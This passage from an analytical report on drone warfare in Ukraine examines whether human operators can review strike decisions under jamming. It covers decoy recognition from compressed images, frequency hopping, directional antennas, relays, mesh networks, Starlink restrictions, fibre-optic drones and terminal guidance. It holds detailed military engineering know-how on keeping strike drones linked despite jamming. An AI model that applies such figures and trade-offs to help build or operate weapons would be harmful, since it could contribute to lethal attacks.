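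The experiments mostly support Scharre on the question he considers. In the 1980 tests, a full frame at 1.6 bits per pixel was about 13 kB, and participants recognised vehicles in such frames once the target was large enough. But an informed decision to attack also depends on whether the vehicle is real, who is near it and whether it is still there. As the table shows, it is much more doubtful that a reduced picture can answer those questions.

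| Question | What one still can settle | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a vehicle? | Usually, even in a coarse frame | A thermal image |
| What type is it? | Often, from the side with 10 cm pixels | A view from another angle |
| Are there people beside it? | Only with pixels of a few centimetres | A later picture |
| Is it a decoy? | Sometimes, if a flaw is visible | Heat, movement, other reports |
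| Is it moving? | No | A second still or a track |
| Did it fire an hour ago? | Rarely | Other reports |
| Is it still there? | No | The drone's own check before acting |

A still is much better at exposing a decoy than at proving that a launcher is real. One visible power cord can be enough to identify a decoy, but the absence of a cord is weak evidence of a real launcher if the picture is too coarse to show one. Suppose half of the launchers that the software flags are decoys, and real launchers never show a flaw. If a sharp crop reveals a flaw in 60% of decoys, seeing no flaw raises the chance that the launcher is real from 50% to 71%. If a coarse crop reveals a flaw in only 10% of decoys, seeing no flaw raises the chance to just 53%.

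An operator can refuse an attack based on one poor picture, but should seldom approve one that way if the target was flagged as a possible decoy. Approval is easier to justify when the doubt is about something a still image can settle, such as odd paint on a truck, and when other reports already place enemy vehicles there and civilians elsewhere. The display can help by showing how much ground each pixel covers. If a pixel covers 40 cm, the operator knows that a 20 cm gap would not show, and can ask for a closer crop or answer "cannot tell".

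## Radio links built to survive jamming

An operator who asks for a closer crop of a suspected decoy needs the link to work a second time near the target, where jamming is usually strongest. Engineers can make the signal harder to jam, shorten the distance it travels, or send it by a route the jammer doesn't cover. If all of these fail, the drone can fly back to where the link works.

### Frequency hopping

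A hopping radio changes frequency many times a second, in an order known to the sender and receiver but not to the enemy. It uses one narrow channel at a time, whereas the coded spreading described earlier fills the whole band at once. The jammer must either spread its power thinly over every channel or block only some of them. If it blocks 20 channels out of 100, the receiver loses about a fifth of the message. The receiver can recover the missing part if the message is sent with a code that can rebuild it from any two thirds of its packets. This code increases the data sent by half, so a 12.5 kB crop takes 3 seconds to send at 50 kbit/s instead of 2.

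Some jammers search for each new frequency the radio uses and follow it. In the running example the jammer is 500 m from the drone, so the detour through the jammer adds at most 1 km to the signal's path. This delays the jamming by at most about 3.3 microseconds, so distance gives almost no protection. The radio has to leave each channel before the jammer reacts. If the jammer needs 1 millisecond to find the signal, a radio that stays on each channel for 10 milliseconds loses 90% of its transmission, and one that stays for half a millisecond loses nothing.

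Hopping radios must stay synchronised, and after an interruption they need time to resynchronise, which uses up part of the same 60 seconds. They also cost more. Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* reports that some Chinese-made radios that switch frequencies together, used on Russian drones, cost over $8,000 each. As a cheaper substitute, FPV crews can use drones with two or three receivers. Gosselin-Malo writes that the antennas on these receivers differ in polarisation, the direction in which a radio wave vibrates. An antenna picks up waves poorly when their polarisation doesn't match its own, so a jammer that overwhelms one receiver may interfere less with another.

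### Directional antennas

A directional antenna at the operator's station mainly helps the operator's answer reach the drone, while one on the drone can help both that answer and the picture the drone sends back. If the drone is flying towards a launcher with a jammer beside it, the jammer is ahead and the operator is behind, so an antenna aimed at the operator points away from the jammer.

Suppose the drone carries a rear-facing antenna that is ten times as sensitive towards the operator and a tenth as sensitive towards the jammer. The jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone falls by 20 dB, and the operator's answer reaches the drone 100 m from the jammer, where it failed before. The picture also reaches the operator with ten times the power, which is just enough for live video at 5 Mbit/s. But the antenna must keep pointing at the operator, so a drone that circles while it waits for an answer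 has a good link for only part of each circle, unless it can steer the antenna.

Electronically steered antennas combine the signals from several small elements so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, reports in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that Russia probably began to field Shahed attack drones with such antennas in June 2025. These antennas usually protect satellite navigation, but the same principle works for a data link. They can cancel signals from only a limited number of directions, so an opponent can respond with more jammers in different places.

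A narrow beam also hides the sender from receivers outside it. This matters because Russian units hunt Ukrainian drone operators as well as their drones. Answering a referral also exposes an operator less than flying an FPV drone, because a 10-byte answer at 1 kbit/s takes less than a tenth of a second to send, while an FPV pilot transmits throughout the flight. The drone making the referral is more exposed than the operator because it has to send the picture. In September 2025, according to ISW, most Russian Supercam reconnaissance drones carried receivers that detected the radio signals of approaching Ukrainian interceptors. The Supercam then turned away and jammed the interceptor's video. A similar receiver could warn a ground unit about a drone that sends pictures while it circles.

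### Relays and carrier drones

A relay receives a message and sends it on. Most relays for drones are themselves drones, because height gives them a view over hills and buildings. Suppose a relay in the running example flies 1 km behind the drone and 9 km from the operator. When the drone is 100 m from the jammer, the relay lowers the ratio at the drone from 40 dB to 20 dB, so the operator's answer arrives. The link to the drone would fail only within about 35 m of the jammer.

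The relay needs protection too. It is 1.1 km from the jammer and still depends on a distant operator, so the ratio at the relay is about 18 dB. The answer gets through at that level, but a jammer 20 times as powerful would block both stages. A Ukrainian source quoted by EurAsian Times describes a Russian carrier drone that delivered FPV drones to a target 40 km behind the front and relayed their control signals and video. The source claims that having the relay so close reduced the effect of jamming "to zero", which is more than the calculation above supports.

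Carrier drones of this kind became common in 2025. On 22 August 2025, Ukrainian forces first reported shooting down a Russian Orlan with two FPV drones under its wings. By that autumn, the Russians were also using the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, as both carrier and relay against supply routes 20 to 25 km from the front. Ukraine's GOGOL-M also carries two FPV drones, according to Army Technology's *Ukraine deploy Gogol M mothership carrying two FPV drones*. In February 2026, video from the Sumy region showed a Shahed releasing an FPV drone. SOFX's *Russian Shahed drones now deploying FPV drones as airborne motherships* calls the video the first visual proof of this.

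When a suspected decoy is referred to an operator, the carrier relaying the messages can also use its own camera to give the operator a second view, from higher up and at a different angle. In a strike on a Kyiv business centre, which Russia publicised on 29 September 2026, one jet-powered drone hit the building while another circled at almost 3 km, relaying the signal and filming.

The carrier has to stay nearby while the operator decides, and it is worth more than the drones it carries. An interviewee in UAS Vision's *Ukraine Tests Drone ‘Motherships’* says his side would not send a reusable carrier against a low-value target, because a failure could mean losing "the entire system". A suspected decoy may be worth nothing, so a crew has a reason to skip the referral and look elsewhere. The opponent usually responds by shooting the relay down. Defence Blog's *Russia claims it downed Ukrainian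 drone carrier* describes a Russian video that appears to show an interceptor drone destroying a Ukrainian carrier, though the identification comes from the Russian side.

### Mesh networks

In a mesh network, every vehicle's radio can pass on messages for the others, and the network chooses the route. If jamming blocks the link between two radios, the message can take another route, provided another radio is within range. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND told the Kyiv Independent that mesh networks could let Russia control drones two to four times farther away than a direct link allows.

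Each hop takes time and capacity. If all the radios share one channel and only one can send at a time, every relay has to send the same data again. The table shows the effect on the 50 kbit/s link, with the 38 seconds available for sending in the running example.

| Relays in the chain | Effective data rate | 12.5 kB crop | 100 kB reduced frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 kbit/s | 2 s | 16 s |
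| One | 25 kbit/s | 4 s | 32 s |
| Two | 16.7 kbit/s | 6 s | 48 s |
| Three | 12.5 kbit/s | 8 s | 64 s |

The cropped image arrives in time through three relays, but the reduced frame arrives late through two. A network loses less when its hops use different frequencies.

The radios on Russian drones are much faster than this. VietNamNet's *Trạm MESH Nga ẩn mình giữa lòng Kyiv* gives data rates from a few megabits per second to more than 70, and a delay of 7 to 10 milliseconds per hop. The head of a company in the field says the drones' networks can have up to 63 hops. At 5 Mbit/s on one shared channel, a crop would cross all 63 in 1.3 seconds, plus at most 0.6 seconds of delay. In NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist and government adviser, puts the practical limit at two or three relays, but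 he is describing drones that a pilot steers live. A referral can tolerate more delay and a lower data rate, so it could use a longer chain. Reliability would then be the main problem. If each hop works 99% of the time, independently of the others, and there are no alternative routes, a message gets through 63 hops only 53% of the time.

Beskrestnov says Russian antennas on towers can reach a drone 220 km away only if it flies high enough to clear the curve of the Earth. A drone that descends to inspect or attack a target loses this line of sight, so it needs a relay. In an attack on his house in April 2026, two high-flying drones relayed signals to two lower ones. He also believes that Russian agents briefly switch on one to three ground relays inside Kyiv as drones approach. A specialist told the Kyiv Independent that this was technically possible. The evidence is indirect, because it rests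 on the absence of other Shaheds in the air that could have acted as relays during one precise strike.

To break a mesh network, an opponent has to jam many frequencies and several receivers at once, or destroy enough relays to leave no route. Bohnert notes that a network stretched for range is easier to jam than one whose radios stay close together, but keeping them close requires more aircraft. In February 2026, ISW doubted that Russia's mesh-equipped Shaheds could match the intensity of the precise strikes it had made with satellite links. Beskrestnov said in April that Ukraine's countermeasures were still insufficient.

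### Satellite terminals

A satellite terminal avoids most ground jammers because its antenna points at the sky. Satellites in low orbit add little delay, and SpaceX's Starlink network is fast enough for live video. Sending a still picture takes almost none of the 60 seconds, so the operator has more time to look at it. The terminal adds weight, and the Hornet's pilots have found that a steep dive can break the connection.

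Russian forces have used Starlink to strike farther behind the front with drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that they obtained terminals through third countries and front men, although the company has never officially sold them in Russia. In late 2025 they fitted terminals to Molniya drones, which normally have an average range of about 30 km, and in January 2026 they were hitting vehicles on a highway up to 100 km behind the front.

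Ukraine and SpaceX stopped this without jamming. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX began to restrict Russian use, and Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals and had all others disconnected. Ukrainian officers reported fewer FPV strikes afterwards. ISW also notes that Rubikon, the main Russian drone unit involved, stopped publishing the locations of its strikes, which may be an effect of the restrictions but could have other explanations.

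The same dependence then hurt Ukraine. Its strike drones use Starshield, a military version of Starlink. The US government controls Starshield, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026). On 14 October 2026, drones began to lose their connections above certain speeds. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold varied between drones and units, from 72 to 161 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports a limit of 160 km/h on the first day and 60 to 80 km/h on the next.

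The drone in the running example flies at about 100 km/h, so a limit of 161 km/h would not affect it, but a limit of 72 km/h would stop it from sending or receiving, even with no jammer nearby. To send a referral, it would have to slow to 72 km/h, which some fixed-wing drones cannot do without stalling.

Accounts conflict on who ordered the limits. Meduza cites Western media whose sources blamed the Trump administration, but Trump denied White House involvement. On 24 October Musk said SpaceX had throttled the service (CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*). The same day, Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections at speeds above 400 km/h. On 12 November President Zelensky announced that the 161 km/h limit was back, and the dispute was still unresolved late that month. ISW, citing two sources in the Ukrainian military leadership,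 reported that the disruptions led to more lost drones and cancelled missions (UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian*). Ukraine's access agreement expires in 2027, in April by one account and in the middle of the year according to Militarnyi's *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027* (2026).

A satellite supplier can disconnect a whole fleet at once, whereas a jammer affects only the drones within its reach. Remote review is therefore vulnerable if commanders design their procedures around a fast link and have no slower one to fall back on. A referral needs so little data that a much weaker satellite service would be enough. Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили* describes one candidate, the Israeli system HiSky, which Ukrainian drones already use, according to media reports. HiSky carries data both ways and switches between satellites when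 the signal weakens, but it cannot carry good live video. An operator could not use it to fly a drone by its camera picture, but the drone could still send a cropped image and wait for an answer.

Both countries also want their own satellite networks. The Ukrainian company HIMERA says it put a test satellite into orbit on 1 October 2026, but continuous coverage of Ukraine would take at least 100 satellites. Russia launched 32 satellites for its Rassvet network in 2026, according to *Russia is building its own Starlink to guide drones like Shaheds* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia already uses them for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Russia's older alternative, a single high-orbit satellite, needs antennas that Beskrestnov considers too large and heavy for drones.

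### Mobile-phone networks and switching between links

A drone with a modem and a SIM card can use the enemy's phone masts. The equipment is light, and 4G networks are usually fast enough for video. ISW cites Russian sources who say that carrier drones used Ukrainian SIM cards. SOFX's *Russia expands use of mothership FPV drone strike tactics* reports a Ukrainian think tank's finding that some FPV drones switch to the phone network after release, once they reach good coverage. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* quotes an analyst who says that Ukrainian drones switched to other links, including phone networks with Russian SIM cards, after losing Starlink near the Russian border.

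Mobile coverage is best near towns and roads and may be missing over a field where a launcher is hidden. The pictures and answers pass through equipment that the enemy controls. Encryption can hide their content, but the enemy can still use the network to locate the modem, block its SIM card or shut down service across a whole area. A shutdown also cuts off the enemy's own civilians, which makes it hard to sustain.

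These links fail for different reasons, so a drone can carry several as backups. The Russian RD-8 carrier reportedly uses ordinary radio, Starlink or mobile networks at up to 150 km. If three links each worked 60% of the time and failed independently, at least one would work 94% of the time. The real figure is lower, because a hill or a steep dive can break several links at once.

A referral can also use two links, with the picture going out by satellite and the answer returning over a slow radio link that resists jamming. The label on the package matters here because the operator may receive the same picture twice and the drone may receive two answers. Switching links also takes time. If a drone waits 10 seconds before abandoning one link and needs 5 more to join another, it loses 15 of the 38 seconds it has for sending. Keeping both links connected avoids the delay but uses more power and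 gives the enemy more signals to detect.

### Flying back to ask

When no link works near the target, a drone can store the picture, withdraw to where it regains contact, send the picture for human review and return with the answer. Engineers call this store-and-forward. The drone must navigate without help while it is out of contact. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes some larger Ukrainian strike drones that can do so by matching the ground below to a stored map.

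In the running example, flying 1 km out and 1 km back at 28 m/s takes about 71 seconds, which exceeds the 60-second window. A fixed-wing drone banking at 45 degrees needs another 9 seconds for each half-turn. Sending a crop, looking at it and answering add 23 seconds, so the whole manoeuvre takes almost two minutes.

If only the uplink has failed, a much shorter withdrawal can be enough. At 100 m from the jammer, the drone can still send its picture but cannot receive the operator's answer until it is about 350 m away. It can send the crop first and withdraw 250 m while the operator looks. The answer arrives 24 seconds after the flag, and the drone is back in position after about 42 seconds. This assumes that the drone knows roughly where reception returns and can find the launcher again after turning its camera away.

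For surveillance, the withdrawal is often worthwhile because the drone may not need to return. A report that a launcher may be hiding in a wood is still useful six minutes later, the time the drone takes to fly back 10 km. Fixed targets such as bridges, fuel depots and bunkers also suit the manoeuvre. A round trip of 10 km each way, including the exchange with the operator, takes about 12.5 minutes and uses 20 km of range. Interia's *Strach w Kijowie. Ukraińskie zdolności bojowe na łasce Muska* puts the Hornet's range at 150 km, so it might be able to spare that distance, but a small FPV drone could not. The drone also has to pass any air defences on the route twice more.

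By the time the drone returns, the operator's approval is six minutes old. The bridge will still be there, but a bus may be crossing it, so the drone can safely act on the approval only if it can detect such changes itself. A suspected launcher that has not moved in 12 minutes is also somewhat more likely to be a decoy than it was when the software flagged it, because real launchers tend to leave soon after firing and decoys tend to stay.

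With two drones, one can keep watching the target while the other carries the picture out of the jammed area and brings the answer back. This takes as long as using a single drone, but the first drone can report whether anything has changed. The drones need only a short-range link to each other, which is much harder to jam than the link to the operator.

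## Control by fibre-optic cable

A drone that trails a glass fibre can send full video and receive commands without using radio, so its operator can review a suspected decoy even when a powerful jammer is next to the decoy. Russia and Ukraine now fly such drones in very large numbers. Most are short-range FPV drones that one pilot steers to one target.

### How the cable works

The fibre is thinner than a fishing line. A machine winds it onto a spool, which the crew fixes to the underside or rear of the drone, and the fibre unwinds in flight. Because the drone carries the spool, it lays the fibre behind it instead of dragging the whole length across the ground. The Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal explains that equipment at the ground station turns the pilot's commands into light, and a converter on the drone turns the light back into electrical signals. The video returns along the same fibre.

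The signal stays inside the glass fibre and no antenna lets jamming in, so a stronger jammer makes no difference. Braszko (2025) notes in *Fiber Optic Drones*, an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, that the drone's electronics still give off very weak signals and that the operator's equipment can leak a little too, though both are hard to detect.

Fibre also loses little signal over distance. *Surviving in Ocean Worlds* (2022), a study of fibre tethers for probes that would melt through the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, gives a loss of under 0.35 dB per kilometre at a common infrared wavelength. The bare fibre on a drone may differ somewhat, but at that rate at least a fifth of the light arrives after 20 km. Over the same distance in free space, a 2.4 GHz radio signal between two simple antennas loses about 126 dB, so less than a trillionth of it arrives. Hills and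 trees weaken the radio signal further but don't affect light in a cable. The pilot therefore keeps the picture during the final descent, when Jajcay's radio pilots often lost theirs.

### What a referral gains

*Redefining Aerial Innovation* (2024), a paper on tethered drones, gives the capacity of a fibre link as up to 10 Gbit/s. At that rate, the 3 MB photograph that takes 480 seconds at 50 kbit/s would take 2.4 milliseconds. Cheap converters are slower, but even at 100 Mbit/s the photograph takes about a quarter of a second. The drone does not need to crop the picture or compress it heavily, so the operator can see the tyre tracks and power cords that a tight crop leaves out. Each drone also has its own fibre, so ten drones do not have to share one channel and crews do not have to wait for a free frequency.

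The operator's speed then sets the limit. In the running example, two looks, including packing, take 42 of the 60 seconds, and a third would end 3 seconds too late. An operator who watches live video needs no packages and can study the launcher for almost the whole minute. The enemy also has no transmission to detect and no reason to switch on a jammer, so a long look is less dangerous than over a radio link.

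Braszko writes that the clearer picture helps soldiers recognise inflatable vehicles and save their ammunition for real ones. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements, and the camera and ground station can limit picture quality even when the cable does not. Verzun (2026) reports in *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line* that Ukrainian units most commonly use analogue stations.

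Suppose an analogue camera has 576 visible lines and a vertical field of view of 60 degrees. At 50 m, each line covers about 10 cm, which is fine enough to identify a vehicle type from the side. For the operator to recognise a 20 cm gap between a decoy's panels, each line must cover about 2.5 cm, so the drone has to come within about 12 m. At 60 km/h, it flies that distance in less than a second.

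The pilot can land the drone to watch the same scene for many minutes. Braszko describes ambushes in which a fibre drone lands beside a road, stops its motors and waits for a vehicle to pass. Fibre drones can also fly where radio fails. A team commander in Ukraine's Achilles regiment told the Kyiv Independent that they are very good for flying into a large shed or hangar to see what is inside and striking it straight away.

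### The spread since 2024

*Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025) reports that Russian forces began using fibre-optic FPV drones in spring 2024. Vlad Sutea, an open-source analyst writing for the Atlantic Council, dates their large-scale use to that August, after Ukrainian troops had crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Those troops depended on a single supply road, where the drones had a steady flow of targets. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025, a result Sutea attributes partly to the drones. He also finds that Kursk accounts for a disproportionate share of the fibre-drone strike videos that Russian bloggers published up to September 2025, though bloggers choose which strikes to show.

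The drones then spread along the rest of the front, and Ukrainian production grew quickly in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) gives defence ministry figures for centrally purchased fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian forces received 374,000 of them in 2025, and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. The monthly average rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. The figures are for deliveries, and some of the drones were faulty or never flew.

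Reported ranges have also grown, but most are maximums. In May 2025 a drone commander in the National Guard's Azov brigade, call sign Yas, told Altman that his unit had used fibre drones at up to 15 km and that Russian ones reached 30 km. Sutea wrote in February 2026 of a Ukrainian model with a range of about 40 km. The Polish business site Forsal reports that Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia had begun to field drones with a range of up to 50 km in late 2025. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast in 2026* (2026), a Ukrainian military source says that drones with a cable of this length could reach the northern and eastern parts of Kharkiv. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives a shorter usual range of 15 to 25 km for most Ukrainian units.

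The share of drones that use cable is harder to establish. In May 2025, Yas said that under 5% of the drones in his battalion did, mainly because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months. In January 2026, an official at a Ukrainian military analysis centre told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre drones made up no more than 15% of drones along the entire front. In September 2026, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they made up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

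These three figures describe a battalion, the whole front and one branch of Ukraine's forces, so they do not form a trend. The Guard's figure is good evidence that a large force can move most of its drone use to cable, but it does not mean that 70% of all Ukrainian drones use cable.

Estimates of Russian use conflict as well. One Ukrainian pilot told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians seemed to have switched almost completely to fibre. In May 2026 an Azov officer on the Dobropillia front told 24 Kanal that the Russians there still used radio control more often. He said his side usually finds a fibre drone only after destroying it, or from the cable it leaves behind. Radio reconnaissance does not help count fibre drones. razomua.media's *Up to 2,000 Drones in Donetsk Region* reports that the National Guard detected 1,800 to 2,000 drones at once in the Azov corps' sector, not counting those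 on fibre.

Russia has also fitted fibre-optic cable to the fixed-wing Molniya drone. ISW dates the first footage of such strikes to 13 and 14 September 2025, in the Kherson area. The design was not widely adopted at first, but on 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov reported a sharp increase in several sectors, without giving numbers. He says in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) that these drones fly at only 50 m, reach up to 30 km and can send high-quality pictures for reconnaissance. An ordinary Molniya has about the same range on average, so the cable protects the link but does not extend the drone's reach.

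### Weight, distance flown and price

A typical spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda, and the drone has to give up some of its warhead or battery to carry it. The table shows how weight, light loss and cost grow with length. It assumes the light loss given earlier, a fibre price of $30 per kilometre and a weight of 60 g per kilometre, so a 20 km spool weighs 1.2 kg.

| Cable length | Light that arrives | Weight | Cost of fibre |
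|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 45% | 0.6 kg | $300 |
| 30 km | 9% | 1.8 kg | $900 |
| 50 km | 2% | 3 kg | $1,500 |
| 100 km | 0.03% | 6 kg | $3,000 |
| 200 km | 0.00001% | 12 kg | $6,000 |

The Hera, a current Ukrainian model, has a 30 km cable and carries a payload of up to 3 kg, according to UA.News' *SkyForce has introduced its new Cronus and Hera fiber-optic FPV drones*. A 50 km spool would weigh as much as that maximum payload. The manufacturer lists a cruising speed of 60 km/h and a flight time of 28 minutes, so the Hera can fly 28 km. Its battery runs out slightly before its cable does, which leaves no time at full range to wait for a reviewer's answer. At 20 km it has about 8 minutes left, more than enough to refer a target for review.

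Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that a Chinese firm offers longer reels of 70, 80 and 100 km in Russia, the longest for about $4,515. The offer was made at a trade exhibition and is not evidence that a drone has flown that far on cable. Safronov also notes that a heavier reel reduces a drone's speed, manoeuvrability and payload.

Cable length also limits the total distance a drone flies, however close it stays to the operator. A drone that circles at 100 km/h unspools another 100 km of fibre every hour, and no current system can reel it back in. At that speed, a surveillance aircraft that stayed up for ten hours would need 1,000 km of fibre, which at the table's rates weighs 60 kg and costs $30,000. Drones hunt Russian supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front. Even a drone that flew straight to a target at that distance would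 need 12 kg of fibre, and only a ten-millionth of the light would get through unless amplifiers boosted it on the way.

Price now limits the use of fibre-optic cable even at short range. UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that good fibre rose from about $4 per kilometre in the spring of 2026 to nearly $30 in November, partly because of demand from data centres. The founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries says the fibre for one 30 km drone can now cost nearly $1,000. Some makers are turning to Starlink terminals, which cost about $300 according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). At $30 per kilometre, a cable longer than 10 km costs more than a terminal.

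Russia and Ukraine both depend on China, which makes more than half of the world's optical fibre. Russia buys in bulk through direct agreements, while hundreds of Ukrainian companies and intermediaries buy separately. Russia's only fibre factory shut down after Ukrainian drones struck it in 2025. A Chinese export ban would hurt both sides, though more slowly than the Starlink restrictions did, because suppliers cannot disable spools that units already have.

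The Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities expects sales of fibre for drones to reach 146 million km in 2026. That would fill 5.8 million spools of 25 km, enough for about 90% of the 6.5 million FPV drones that UA.News says the two countries plan to build. Radio drones are still common, so the forecast looks high unless much of the fibre is wasted, wound onto longer spools or sold to other buyers.

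### Breaks, snags and physical defences

Sources disagree about how easily the cable breaks. Taifun's *Fiber-Optic Drones*, a page by the Typhoon unit, calls snapping and tangling the operator's biggest challenge. A Ukrainian quoted by The Moscow Times (2025) says that the fibre snaps in undergrowth and that a single car or animal crossing it can cut the link. But Braszko reports that fast drones release their cable without tangling, even in forests. Beskrestnov supports him, saying in RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War* that fibre drones have ended the safety Ukrainian soldiers once had on forest roads, where trees blocked the enemy's radio signals.

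Both accounts can be true of different flights. A fast, fairly straight run leaves little time for the fibre to snag, while turns and delays add risk. Braszko himself warns that a drone circling an object can easily wrap its cable around it. So while a radio drone can circle at a safe distance as it waits for the operator to answer a referral, a fibre drone does better to hover or land.

A break in the cable ends the referral at once, since the pictures and commands share one fibre. A jammed radio can often still send a short answer at a slower rate, but a cut cable cannot transmit at all. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says in the institute's *In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won* that units often send two or three drones on a mission for backup and reconnaissance. If each cable survived 80% of the time, independently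 of the others, at least one of two would survive 96% of the time. The second drone could also show the operator a suspected decoy from another side.

Some faults arise during manufacture. Drone fibre has no protective sheath, and a kink or an uneven winding can ruin the spool. Ukrainska Pravda reports that most Ukrainian winding machines are homemade and that a momentary power cut can spoil a whole batch. One crew commander said that the crew's vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

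These problems help explain why cable has not made strikes reliable. Yas estimates that a fully working fibre drone has about a 50% chance of hitting its target, and that a radio drone's chance of even reaching its target can fall to 30%. Both figures come from one commander. If the first is right, about half of the fibre sorties fail without any jamming. Yas names pilot error, torn cables and accidental explosions among the causes.

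The defender can also attack the drone itself. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, the analyst Samuel Bendett says the spool makes these drones larger, heavier and slower, which exposes them to small arms and physical barriers. The Azov officer says mobile gun crews destroy a considerable share of the drones before they reach their targets. Fedorov has promoted a gun turret that finds and tracks incoming drones by itself and fires after an operator presses a button. More than ten Ukrainian units had it by May 2026. Sutea also lists nets, radar and acoustic sensors, and concludes that no single countermeasure works everywhere. All these defences give the drone's operator a reason to attack quickly rather than take a long look, because a drone hovering in front of a suspicious launcher is an easy target.

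The cable can also endanger the pilot, especially if the crew keeps launching from one spot. Cables glint in sunlight, and when several lead back to the same place, an observer can guess where the crew is. The Moscow Times reports that crews have to move often for this reason. A single cable is probably much harder to follow among many others, and Sutea describes farmland and forest covered with discarded fibre, most of which leads to positions that crews have already left.

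### One cable, one pilot

Each cable normally connects one drone to one control station, where a pilot steers throughout the flight. Gosselin-Malo reports that training a beginner takes at least three months and that Typhoon is short of pilots. Because manufacturers of fibre equipment use incompatible systems, crews have had to carry three to five different stations. In April 2026 Ukraine announced trials of a common station.

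One person could in principle supervise several fibre drones if they flew themselves between decisions. ISW cites a Russian industry source who claimed in August 2025 that new software lets an operator switch between several FPV drones in flight. Drones on cables would also have to keep their fibres from crossing. DARPA's CODE demonstration, in which one commander directed up to 16 aircraft, would have needed a cable for each, and aircraft that regroup and search an area together would soon tangle them. Braszko mentions a carrier drone on a cable that launches smaller fibre drones, but a break in the carrier's cable could cut off all of them. An operator who takes 20 seconds for each look can answer at most three referrals a minute, even with perfect cables and uncompressed live video.

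### Whether cable proves that humans can stay in control

Hundreds of thousands of these drones keep a human pilot in control under some of the heaviest jamming in the world. Two armies have paid more for them and accepted smaller warheads and lower speeds to get a link that jamming cannot break. If a commander has fibre spools, a pilot for each drone and a target within about 25 km, jamming alone is therefore not a reason to leave the attack decision to software.

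The argument does not apply to the aircraft that most need remote review, which are those that search far behind the front or fly in teams under one supervisor. They cannot use cable because of its weight, the distances involved and the risk of tangling. Even within cable range, if fibre stays expensive or pilots remain scarce, armies may choose onboard guidance, which can finish an attack after the link fails.

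Success in steering drones is also weak evidence about how well people would review flagged inputs, because the tasks differ. An FPV pilot usually sets out to hit a target and watches it continuously. A reviewer may be supervising several aircraft when software interrupts with a referral, and must then judge an object they have not seen before.

A working link does not ensure good judgement either. Tollast speaks of a Russian "human safari" tactic, in which drone pilots hunt civilians in Ukrainian towns. These pilots can see their targets and have full control of their drones, yet they choose to attack. In less extreme cases, a pilot with a few minutes of battery left may attack a target without being sure it is a launcher, because the drone cannot come back for another try.

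The public figures cover deliveries, ranges and hits, but not how often pilots of fibre-optic drones recognised a decoy or called off an attack after seeing civilians nearby. A unit could find out by reviewing its recorded video, including flights in which the pilot chose not to attack, and comparing each decision with what was later found at the target.

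## Terminal guidance: a human marks the target before the link is lost

Unlike a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot connected to the drone until impact, terminal guidance is designed to work after the link fails. The pilot marks a target while the picture is still good, and onboard software steers the drone over the last stretch. Ukrainian crews and manufacturers often call this last-mile guidance. In mid-2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, told Reuters that a simple system would cost about $150 per drone, a fraction of the current price of a 30 km fibre-optic cable.

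### From the mark to the impact

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses, and jamming had defeated two attempts to hit them with ordinary drones. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. His navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed they had found the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the software took over. The drone lost its connection during the descent but kept correcting its course and hit an outer wall. A second drone filmed the impact, though it was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

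According to CSIS, the pilot of a drone with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, flies to the area on live video, with an enlarged view in a corner of the screen. After recognising the target, the pilot locks onto it, and the drone begins its final descent without further commands. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards thinner armour. In a similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame and another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the view changes.

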